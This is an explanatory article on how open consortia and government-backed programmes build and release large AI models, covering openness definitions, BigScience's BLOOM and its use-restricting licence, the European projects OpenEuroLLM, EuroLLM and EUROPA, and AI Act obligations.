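# Open consortia and closed national programmes for training large AI models

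## Consortia, national programmes and degrees of openness

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, from translation to writing software. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that encode what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

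Most well-known models come from single companies. Some come from a national programme, an effort that one government funds or directs for its own country's aims. Others come from a consortium, meaning several legally separate organisations that build a model together under agreed rules. Any of these builders can publish the weights or keep them private. Knowing how many builders there were does not tell you which they chose, though debates about "open" and "sovereign" AI sometimes run as if it did. (Sovereign AI is AI that a country can run and change without another country's permission.)

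### How developers make a large model

Developers start by collecting text, images or sound, much of it from the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want. They must also choose which languages to include and decide how to handle copyrighted works and personal information. These choices affect what they can do later. For example, a developer that trains on material it has no right to redistribute cannot publish its whole dataset.

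A project also needs computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that pretraining, the long first round of training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few universities or ministries own machines on that scale, so whoever grants the machine time can stop a project before it begins.

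During pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers have to choose the model's size and design before pretraining starts. Instead of pretraining a model themselves, they can further train weights that someone else has published, creating a derivative model.

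Adapting an existing model can take far less computing than training one from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, includes training figures collected from model developers. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights took about 6.4 million hours of chip time. The SEA-LION project in Singapore adapted a Llama model of the same size to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 hours, a little over 1 per cent of that. Figures like these often cover only the final training run, so the real totals are probably higher in both cases.

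Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for outputs they prefer. Whoever runs this stage decides which requests the model refuses and how it handles disputed history or politics. Lu and colleagues list this power over norms and framing among the reasons a government might want its own model.

People easily confuse the two remaining decisions, release and deployment. Release means giving outsiders access to the model; deployment means putting a working system into service, usually with filters, a chat window and other software. A university can publish a model's weights without running a service, while a company can serve millions of customers and keep the weights on its own computers. After launch, someone still has to watch for misuse, issue corrections and decide when use must stop. Different organisations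 sometimes take different steps, so the question of who built a model can have more than one right answer.

### Who decides, who receives the weights, who controls deployment

The parties that decide are those that can choose the data, the size and the aims of training, and those that can halt the work. The evidence for who they are is a grant agreement, a consortium agreement or a charter. A ministry may fund a model and leave every technical choice to the builders, or it may attach conditions that bind them for years. Press releases about partnerships are poor evidence of who pays or who decides. Similarly, the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, includes a project only if there is both a documented instrument, such as a law, a contract or a grant agreement, and a material contribution from government.

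Finding out who receives a model's weights requires checking both the licence and the download page. The weights may be licensed but not available to download, or available under a licence that forbids what a hospital or ministry wants to do with them. A developer can also publish only the base model or only the post-trained version.

Deployment control is the power to decide who may use a model, for what, and when use must stop. With a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer, evidence of this control is usually in the terms of service and sometimes in a government order. The US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, and according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* the main reaction abroad was worry about an American "kill switch".

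A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this power. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall copies that people have already saved. The licence may still forbid some uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find the user and, ultimately, go to court.

### From a paid service to a fully open model

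The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies models by what outsiders can access. The table uses that scale but omits models that outsiders cannot use.

| Degree | Example | A user can | A user cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Midjourney v7 | Use the model through the developer's app or website | Build it into other software |
| Access through code (an API) | Claude 4, from Anthropic | Send requests from their own programs | Hold the weights, or carry on if the developer cuts access |
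| API with fine-tuning | GPT-5, from OpenAI | Also adapt the model with their own examples | Take the adapted model elsewhere |
| Open-weight | Llama 4, from Meta; DeepSeek R1 | Download, run and modify the model, and keep the copy | Retrace the training, or check what data went in |
| Weights, code and data, with limits on use | BLOOM, from BigScience | Also study how the developers trained it | Use it for purposes the licence forbids |
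| Fully open | OLMo, from the US institute Ai2 | Do all of this for any purpose | Repeat the training without paying for the chips |

Some arrangements fall between these rows. A vendor can install a dedicated copy of a closed model inside a government-approved cloud, so that sensitive data stay there and the model version does not change unexpectedly. Lu and colleagues still class this as buying.

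The biggest practical difference between the degrees of openness in the table is whether users can download the model. Those who download it have what the UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) calls "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". But the developer then loses many of its means of detecting and disrupting misuse.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". Developers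 often use the term "open source" more loosely, for any downloadable model.

The definition requires developers to describe all their training data, including how they obtained, selected and filtered it, and to say where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. It does not require them to release all the data. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative explains that developers cannot freely distribute all raw data. Outsiders therefore have to trust the description of the parts that cannot be shared. However, requiring full release would exclude any model trained partly on confidential records, even if its developers were open about everything else.

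BLOOM's builders published its weights, code and data, but the model still fails the test, which requires freedom to use a model for any purpose, because its licence restricts some uses.

The definition gives a yes or a no. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database of generative models, gives a profile instead. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who launched it, compare openness to press freedom: it comes in degrees and it has several parts. By August 2026 the index had twelve criteria in three groups:

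- Under availability, it covers the training data and the weights, each scored separately for the base model and for the version that users meet, and the training code.
- Under documentation, it covers explanations of the code and the hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, and standard fact sheets for the model and for the data.
- Under access, it covers the licences.

BLOOMZ, a post-trained version of BLOOM, ranked third on the list that August, behind YuLan-Mini and Apertus, so a model can evidently fail the Open Source Initiative's test and still be more open than nearly all others.

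*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide to the index, separates four things a developer might disclose. A list of sources helps people who want to know whether their rights are affected. The exact mixture helps theorists, the filtering method helps anyone trying to replicate the model, and the full dataset helps those who want to develop it further. Disclosing any one of the four is enough to earn a good mark for data, so a model can earn it with a list of sources from which nobody could rebuild the data. A model described as "fully open" ought to disclose enough for others to do so.

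### Two choices, four combinations

Set the number of builders against the fate of the weights, and four combinations appear.

| | Weights published | Weights withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Moein, Oman's model for internal government use |
| **Many parties** | Prelude 9B, from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM | GPT-NL, from three Dutch organisations |

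An open consortium brings together many parties and publishes its model weights. One example is OpenEuroLLM, which released the weights of Prelude 9B along with the training code, the logs and much of the data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). A closed national programme, such as Moein, is run by a single party that withholds the weights. Closed companies like Anthropic also work this way, but no government directs them as it would a national programme. These two categories leave out DeepSeek, which built its models alone and published the weights, and GPT-NL, whose builders worked together but did not publish theirs.

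GPT-NL is the hardest of the four to classify. Its builders are the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. They publish the source code and detailed information about the dataset, but release the weights only under a controlled licence. TNO's *GPT‑NL* page explains that the builders want to know who uses the model so that they can tell users about changes, for instance after a data owner opts out. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) adds that users must request the weights and pay for them, because the terms of the public subsidy require the project to recover its running costs. This grant condition is evidence about who decides, and it also partly determines who receives the weights.

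The Dutch government put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, which makes it a national programme as well as a consortium. Similarly, a group led by the operator SK Telecom built the model A.X K1 within a South Korean government programme and published its weights under a permissive licence. The table's rows therefore group models by who built them, regardless of who paid. Its columns cover only the openness of the weights, so they do not show that GPT-NL is arguably more open than DeepSeek R1 about its data.

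CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that policy debates present a false choice between fully sovereign technology, which is assumed to be closed, and fully open technology. It says countries actually mix the two and settle for partial sovereignty.

### How common government-backed models are

CNAS published the first edition of its index in April 2026, with data up to January. The index covers projects in which a government materially supports domestic computing, models or data for stated national goals. A model project with a disclosed budget can qualify with as little as $250,000 of public money. A cross-border consortium such as OpenEuroLLM counts once.

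Chavez (2026), one of the index's makers, reports in the essay *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that the index held 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, 50 of them large language models. Of the 40 language models whose developers disclosed how they were built, 17 were trained from scratch, 19 started from existing open weights, and 4 used both approaches.

The 23 projects that used existing weights named 36 base models between them, as several used more than one. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of these, and US companies as a whole for nearly two-thirds. Many "sovereign" models therefore depend on a foreign company continuing to publish its weights, and Chavez reports that both Meta and Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, have signalled a more closed approach. A country that has already downloaded Llama can keep using that version but could lose access to the next one.

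Closed national programmes are the exception among these governments. Chavez counts 43 of the 50 projects as open, but six of those had only announced a release, so 37 had published weights. Of the 37, 26 used permissive licences and 11 attached conditions such as a ban on commercial use. Three projects, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, were clearly closed, and the status of the other four was unclear.

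By August the count had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), though four-fifths of the additions in the first half of the year were for infrastructure such as data centres. CNAS's figures differ on the share of model projects that train from scratch. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's own page, lists 21 out of roughly 63, or about a third, while the August commentary puts the share at about 40 per cent.

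All these counts exclude the United States and China, whose companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. They also rely on public documents, so they would miss a secret military model, and the true share of closed projects may be somewhat higher than three in fifty. About two-thirds of the models in the index that were trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The governments that tend to publish their models are therefore working well behind the frontier, and the same tendency may not hold for a government that has one of the most capable models.

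## BigScience and the BLOOM model, 2021 to 2022

BigScience was a research collaboration that began in January 2021 and produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, in July 2022. More than 1,200 people registered for it, most of them volunteers. The collaboration trained the model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris, and made its weights available to anyone who accepts the licence.

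The idea for BigScience came out of conversations between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most published AI models; Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the public body that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer; and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the national computing centre that operates it. According to *BigScience*, the project's own case study (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three began by asking what a machine with nearly 2,700 graphics chips could do for AI research, and soon settled on training a very large language model. Companies were training most such models in private, with no oversight by outside researchers or the people the models might harm.

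### The grant and the training run

The French grant consisted of time on the machine. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) puts its value at an estimated €3 million and dates the final training run from 11 March to 6 July 2022. BigScience released BLOOM on 12 July.

Sources disagree about how much computing this took, probably because they use different units. BigScience Workshop's *BLOOM* (2024), the main technical paper, gives 1,082,990 compute hours on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, while GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) gives the equivalent of 5 million hours. Running 384 chips for 117 days comes to about 1.08 million chip-hours, which matches the paper's figure, and BigDATAwire (2022) describes the grant as five million hours of ordinary processor time. The paper also attributes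 only 37 per cent of the project's computing emissions to the final run, and the rest to trial runs, testing and similar work.

The engineers spent several months on one of those trials, a model with 104 billion weights, and Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the result "a complete failure". They were storing numbers in a 16-bit format that cannot hold values much above 65,000, and they think this is why training kept becoming unstable. The final run used a different 16-bit format, supported by the A100 chips, that is less precise but has a far wider range, and it went fairly smoothly. GENCI's president credited the project's success partly to an extension of Jean Zay early in 2022.

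### How BigScience made decisions

BigScience began with ten proposed working groups and grew to thirty, covering subjects such as data sourcing, model design, evaluation, law and the environment. Participants could join several groups or start new ones. Each group had chairs who organised its work, and the chairs held a joint call every two weeks. Most discussion took place in writing, on Hugging Face's messaging system and in shared documents that all participants could read.

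When a decision affected several groups, their chairs and any other interested members talked until they had dealt with every major objection. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) distinguish this from unanimity, since people could still disagree at the end. In a few cases the participants gave up on consensus and asked one of the core organisers to decide.

An ethical charter set out the values behind these decisions: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Its drafters borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, which let participants from different traditions interpret each value differently. After months of work, they put the final version to the members in a questionnaire, because many had no time for the debates. The charter served as a common starting point for the licence, the data rules and the model's documentation,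 and any member had the right to object to its values. It was a moral commitment among participants, and it referred readers to the licence and the documentation for what outsiders might do with the model.

Fewer people carried out the training run. Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to it from start to finish, employed the project's two programme managers, and paid for all the infrastructure apart from Jean Zay's computing. Engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia, whose software the project used, gave advice, and some of the Microsoft developers spent many weeks working on what the project needed. IDRIS staff looked after the machine, and volunteers from the engineering group helped. Volunteers could influence which languages BLOOM was trained on or which uses its licence prohibited, but those outside the engineering group had much less say over the training run.

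The French state took part through GENCI, the research ministry and the CNRS, the national research organisation to which IDRIS belongs. It could have stopped the project by refusing machine time, but none of the project's own accounts describes a ministry choosing the data, languages or licence terms. BigScience was therefore more a publicly supported consortium than a national programme. The state mainly influenced the schedule, because the machine was available only for a limited period, which set the deadline for preparing the training text.

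### Collecting and governing the text

The project's training text, ROOTS, combined 498 datasets totalling 1.61 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they expanded from Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages of Africa, and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent speakers could then add another language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing.

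Volunteers identified 252 sources at hackathons they ran with groups such as Masakhane, a network for research on African languages. These sources held too little text for a model of BLOOM's size, so the team took 38 per cent of the corpus from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language, which were meant to remove spam and garbled pages without judging pages by their subject. The team also removed near-duplicates and stripped out personal details, such as social security numbers, that it could identify in the OSCAR pages.

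The amount of text in ROOTS varies widely by language. English makes up about 30 per cent of it by size. The Niger-Congo languages are nearly half of the 46 languages but have only about 0.4 gigabytes between them, or 0.025 per cent of the total. For Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, the team had 170 kilobytes, less text than an ordinary novel. Although BLOOM was trained on all 46 languages, that number is a poor guide to how well it could write in each.

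For the longer term, the data governance group designed an international network in which rights holders would sign agreements with the organisations hosting their text, specifying what others could use it for. The project ran out of time to set up the network fully. In the meantime, the team asked some rights holders for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate until late in processing so that it could treat each according to its own terms.

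This separation also made a partial release possible. The *BLOOM* paper reports that the project could distribute 223 of the 498 components, given their licences, privacy concerns and agreements with the owners. Researchers who needed the rest could apply to join the project's continuing analysis of the corpus. Outsiders could therefore study much of the data but could not simply download all of it and repeat the training.

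### What went badly

Akiki and colleagues could link only 365 of the people who registered to a direct contribution to the published results. Those whose location they could identify lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States, whereas Hugging Face's announcement gave the number of countries as more than 70. Some of the other registrants may have helped in unrecorded discussions, but the press releases' figure of a "thousand researchers" overstates how many people built the model.

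The organisers also surveyed participants at the end, but only 24 people replied, about 2 per cent of those registered. Respondents liked the project's openness and rated communication highly within their own groups but much lower between groups. People who joined late struggled to navigate the many channels, and some criticised the dominance of English. Several wanted more central direction. The respondents were probably among the more committed participants, so their complaints may understate the problem.

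BigScience was not a legal entity. This made it easy for employees of technology companies to join without going through their managers, though it put off companies with cautious legal departments. It also left the project unable to pay contributors or buy licences for text. All the work depended on people's motivation and the time they could spare from their jobs.

Consensus was slow but the machine's schedule was fixed, so work that should have happened in sequence, such as settling the rules for data before collecting it, had to happen in parallel. Hugging Face often assigned staff to keep the work on schedule. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without those staff, and advise later projects to appoint programme managers early. They also concede that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model using existing web data. The extra people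 brought expertise in law, ethics and individual languages, which was the part of BigScience that a company could least easily have copied in 2022.

### The Responsible AI Licence

BigScience first considered a ban on commercial use. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in a later part of *Social Context of LLMs*, explain that the group found "commercial" hard to define and often beside the point, since a use can be harmful whether or not anyone makes money from it. It wrote a licence that restricts particular uses instead. BigScience (2022) listed thirteen things that users may not do with BLOOM:

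- break any applicable law;
- exploit or harm minors;
- spread provably false information in order to hurt others;
- generate or spread personal information that could be used to harm someone;
- generate or spread content without clearly disclosing that a machine wrote it;
- defame or harass people;
- impersonate people;
- make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations;
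- discriminate against or harm people because of their social behaviour or personality;
- exploit a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, to manipulate its members in harmful ways;
- discriminate on legally protected grounds;
- give medical advice or interpret medical results;
- generate information for use in the justice system, policing, immigration or asylum, for example to predict who will commit a crime.

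Most of these cover conduct that is already illegal or widely condemned, but the last two rule out whole fields of work, including uses that might do good. For example, a clinic that used BLOOM to explain test results to patients in Yoruba would be in breach.

The restrictions also apply to derivatives of BLOOM, which include versions trained further and other models trained on BLOOM's output to behave like it. A company that makes a derivative may charge for it and add its own terms, but it must include the thirteen restrictions in its agreements with users and give a copy of the licence to anyone who receives the model. The same duty applies to a company that offers BLOOM as an online service without sharing the weights. The source code is exempt because BigScience released it under an ordinary open-source licence.

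### Who could enforce it

The BLOOM licence reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Once people had downloaded the weights, however, these terms could be enforced only through legal action.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) examined a later, general version of the licence, which keeps the wording at issue. He points out that a company passing the model on must make the restrictions enforceable, which is different from having to enforce them, and that the text doesn't specify who may do so. Mitchell found it unclear whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or whether the company would have to act, if one of the company's users harassed somebody with an adapted BigScience model. He thinks a stronger licence would give victims a clear right to enforce the terms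 and require companies to report suspected violations up the licensing chain.

BLOOM's licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a loose group with no legal entity, budget or staff of its own. It is therefore unclear who would have hired lawyers to enforce the licence.

The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduces the general version of the licence, leaves enforcement to the discretion of whoever releases a model. It argues that the restrictions deter misuse because legal action always remains possible, but accepts that including them will sometimes not be enough. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat of legal action can deter people who have something to lose. A hospital or a large company would therefore probably obey the licence, but an anonymous harasser could ignore it.

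### Whether BLOOM is open source

The thirteen restrictions keep BLOOM from meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. The initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, a summary of a webinar with some of the licence's authors, records the argument that "open source" should keep its established meaning and that models with use restrictions need another name, such as "responsible source".

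The authors reply that they use "open" to mean free of charge, with broad rights to reuse, adapt and pass on the model. According to the RAIL Initiative, anyone who thinks a forbidden use would be harmless can ask the licensor for an exception, though it is unclear whom BLOOM's users should ask. This explains the label but does not answer the objection, because the open-source definition rules out having to ask for permission.

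A better defence of the model comes from a commenter in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the Initiative's forum. The commenter accepts that the post-trained version, BLOOMZ, fails the test, but thinks access to data and training code matters more than the licence on the weights. The French company Mistral, for example, has released weights under a standard open-source licence without the data or training code. BLOOM is more useful than Mistral's model to a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but less useful to a business that wants legal certainty.

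### After 2022

Hugging Face called BLOOM "the seed of a living family of models" at its release. By then BigScience, the organisation that had developed the model and written the rules for it, was already breaking up. It had held its closing workshop on 27 May 2022, six weeks before the training run ended, and in June Jernite, Talat and colleagues wrote that the collaboration was winding down in its current form. Some working groups carried on for a while, and the project produced BLOOMZ by training BLOOM on examples of 16 kinds of task.

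BLOOM's abilities are now of historical interest. Its builders found it competitive with other models of the time, and more so after post-training. While BLOOM was still training, other researchers published evidence that models of its size needed much more text than developers had been giving them. The team responded by adding only 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of repeated text to the original 341 billion. Running the full model took about eight A100 chips, so many people who were free to download it had to use a hosted copy or one of the five smaller versions.

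The licence spread more widely than the model. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, adapted it for their release in August 2022. BigCode, a follow-up project that builds models for writing software, also modified BigScience's text to produce its *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* licence. Other BigScience offshoots included BigLAM, which works with libraries, archives and museums, and a consortium for models that combine speech and text. The European Commission funded that consortium, and later OpenEuroLLM, whereas BigScience's volunteers had worked without a formal grant.

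## OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM and EUROPA in the European Union

Three later European consortia have firmer arrangements with public funders than BigScience had. OpenEuroLLM, an alliance of 20 organisations that began work in early 2025, is building models for all the official languages of the European Union. EuroLLM, a smaller research group centred on Lisbon, has released models for the same languages since 2024. EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, won a European Commission competition on 19 June 2026 to build a model with more than 400 billion weights.

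OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM and EUROPA all depend on EuroHPC, a body through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers. It had procured 12 by February 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

| | OpenEuroLLM | EuroLLM | EUROPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Charles University, Prague, with AMD Silo AI | Researchers in Lisbon | Domyn, Milan |
| Public support | €20.65 million from the EU, and over 10 million chip-hours | Several research grants, and EuroHPC time | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year |
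| Largest official model so far | Prelude 9B, December 2026 | EuroLLM-22B, December 2025 | None yet; about 500 billion weights planned for 2027 |
| What outsiders receive | Weights, code, logs and most of the data | Weights, code and much of the data | Weights and architecture, at a minimum |

### OpenEuroLLM's grant and its computing time

Charles University coordinates the OpenEuroLLM grant, and its researcher Jan Hajič leads the project. Silo AI, a Finnish lab owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* page lists 18 participants besides Charles University, one fewer than the project's own count. They include universities, companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn, and the operators of several supercomputers. SURF, one of the builders of GPT-NL, is also a member. The EU pays €20.65 million of the €37.4 million budget,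 or about 55 per cent.

The grant requires the models to cover every official EU language and comply with the AI Act, and the project has promised to publish its data and training resources. The European Commission relies on grant documents to hold projects to such promises. Its *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), a call for proposals in the same funding programme, has sections on milestones, deliverables, eligible costs, reporting and payment. Under the EU's standard grant agreement, the recipients own what they produce, but the funder can reduce, suspend or end the grant if they do not do the work. The Commission can therefore withhold money from OpenEuroLLM but cannot claim the weights or decide who uses them.

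The consortium makes the technical choices, many of them by experiment. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes a series of models with 2 billion weights, each trained on a different mixture of languages. The results guide the choice of mixture for larger models. Sampo Pyysalo of the University of Turku is the technical lead. Hajič thanks "especially the core partners" for the first year's results, which suggests that a few organisations did most of the work, as at BigScience.

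Computing time came later and separately from the grant. In December 2025, about ten months into the project, EuroHPC awarded it more than 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers, as OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced, equivalent to about 1,140 chips running for a year. The engineers had to write software that would run on all four machines, but using several machines means no single computing centre can stop the project. Hajič said in March 2026 that, even with this award, finding enough computing time for the final models remained a significant challenge.

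### What OpenEuroLLM has released

In its first year, OpenEuroLLM produced research materials and small test models. It built MixtureVitae, a large training dataset of permissively licensed text, with partners outside the consortium. It worked with EuroLLM on a synthetic dataset for languages that have too little text online. It also set up a catalogue of training data and put copies of the data on several EuroHPC machines, so that other teams would not have to collect and store it again.

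OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B, its first official model, in early December 2026. According to the *Prelude 9B* announcement, the design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the consortium trained its own weights and made its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces for the model to process. The training run used 1,024 chips on the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna and about 10 trillion tokens of text in 35 languages. English, mathematics and code make up 80 per cent of the mixture, leaving about 2 trillion tokens for all the other languages.

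Prelude is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with none of BLOOM's thirteen restrictions on use. Besides the weights, code and logs, the consortium published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If the finished model gets names wrong in Norwegian, for example, a researcher can test earlier copies to see when the problem appeared. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) notes that the data for the last phase, about 2 trillion tokens, are still missing. Until the consortium publishes them, nobody else can repeat the whole run.

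Prelude is also a base model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The consortium promised a post-trained version within weeks. OpenEuroLLM's second page on the model, also titled *Prelude 9B*, says that work on a 32-billion-weight model has begun.

### How EuroLLM built its 22-billion-weight model

EuroLLM is funded from several sources rather than through one large contract. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) credits the EU Horizon Europe project UTTER, a European Research Council grant, Portugal's recovery plan and three EuroHPC computing grants. Its authors belong to 13 institutions, including universities in Lisbon, Paris, Edinburgh and Pittsburgh, and some contributed while working at the translation company Unbabel. Research grants usually leave design choices to the researchers, and the report presents the architecture, data and release as the team's own decisions.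 The funders' main power was probably to refuse further grants, particularly for computing time.

The model has 22.6 billion weights in 54 layers and covers 35 languages: the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, including Arabic, Catalan and Ukrainian. The team kept the tokenizer and most of the design from its earlier models, which had 1.7 billion and 9 billion weights. Pretraining used about 4 trillion tokens in three phases:

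- The first phase covered 3.6 trillion tokens of broad data.
- The second covered 400 billion tokens of better data, while the size of each adjustment to the weights shrank to a tenth of its peak.
- In the last phase the adjustments shrank to zero. The team used its best data here and extended the length of text that the model can handle from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000.

To judge the quality of web pages, the team trained a small model to score their educational value from 0 to 5, then sorted the pages into three tiers, one for each phase. It added code, mathematics, books, Wikipedia and pairs of translated sentences. For post-training it assembled about 10.6 million examples of instructions and answers, 60 per cent of them in English.

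The team trained EuroLLM-22B from scratch but used foreign models to produce some of the training data. It used Qwen models to rewrite and grade mathematics problems for pretraining, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models to write many of the answers for post-training. This would have been harder if American and Chinese companies had kept their models closed.

The EuroLLM group published its base and post-trained models, multilingual web data, post-training data and code. The European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* entry lists the licence as Apache 2.0 and records that the technical report names the other pretraining datasets and their versions.

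The report compares the post-trained model with others of roughly similar size. These scores, selected from its results, are out of 100. The first three models are fully open and the last three are open-weight.

| Model | General knowledge, English (MMLU) | General knowledge, EU languages (MMMLU) | Translation, EU languages (WMT24++) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 69.8 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 53.9 |
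| Apertus-70B, Switzerland | 67.9 | 61.7 | 76.0 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, United States | 80.1 | 68.2 | 74.3 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B, France | 77.3 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 73.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B, United States | 80.4 | 75.8 | 84.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen-3-32B, China | 84.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 75.0 |

EuroLLM-22B translates about as well as the best of these models and better than Apertus, which has three times as many weights. It is far behind in coding, and behind all three open-weight models in general knowledge, even in European languages. The team ran these tests itself and used three AI models to mark the answers in all tests except translation. All the rival models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the table may understate what some of them can do.

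### The competition that EUROPA won

The Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 to select one project. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) summarises the rules. A private company had to lead, and participating companies had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion weights and expertise in all the official languages. The model must have at least 400 billion weights, comply with the AI Act and follow open-science principles, "including open weights and architecture".

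These rules would have excluded OpenEuroLLM as it stands, since a university leads it and its co-leader has an American owner. They are also stricter than those of an earlier EU contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, which was for single small companies. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that the challenge's winners had to build a model with at least 30 billion weights, but could keep it private if they published their research findings. EUROPA does not have that option. However, the summary does not mention training data, so Domyn could probably meet the condition by releasing the model's weights while disclosing little about how it was trained.

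The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, and technical support. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) says that the resulting models should be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. During that year, the Commission can probably best enforce its conditions through its control over the machines.

EuroHPC may have less leverage over Domyn than over a university. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that the company raised about $1.1 billion, nine-tenths of it borrowed, to expand its own supercomputer in southern Italy, which has close to 6,000 Nvidia chips. Domyn sells models to banks, insurers, defence contractors and governments that want to own a model instead of renting one. It could carry on without EuroHPC, and it has commercial reasons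 to keep some data and features for customers instead of putting them in the public model.

Domyn's main partner is Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, which also belongs to OpenEuroLLM. Domyn has already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion weights, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*, so it has worked at nearly the required scale. It compared its larger current model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, but Stanciuc notes that nobody has independently reproduced the results.

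By late October 2026 EUROPA had no model. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) gives a planned size of about 500 billion weights and an expected release in 2027. In October 2026 Domyn released a separate model with 4 billion weights, which it had trained on Leonardo. When the Commission chose EUROPA, it described 400 billion weights as a scale associated with the world's most advanced systems (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has more than five times as many weights as EUROPA's planned model.

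### What the AI Act requires of open models

All three consortia have promised to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, or must do so as providers. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include most foundation models, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that publish their models under an open-source licence have fewer obligations, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

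| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

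To qualify for the lighter treatment under Article 53, a provider must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and must publish the weights and information about the architecture and intended use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. GPT-NL's controlled licence would presumably not qualify either.

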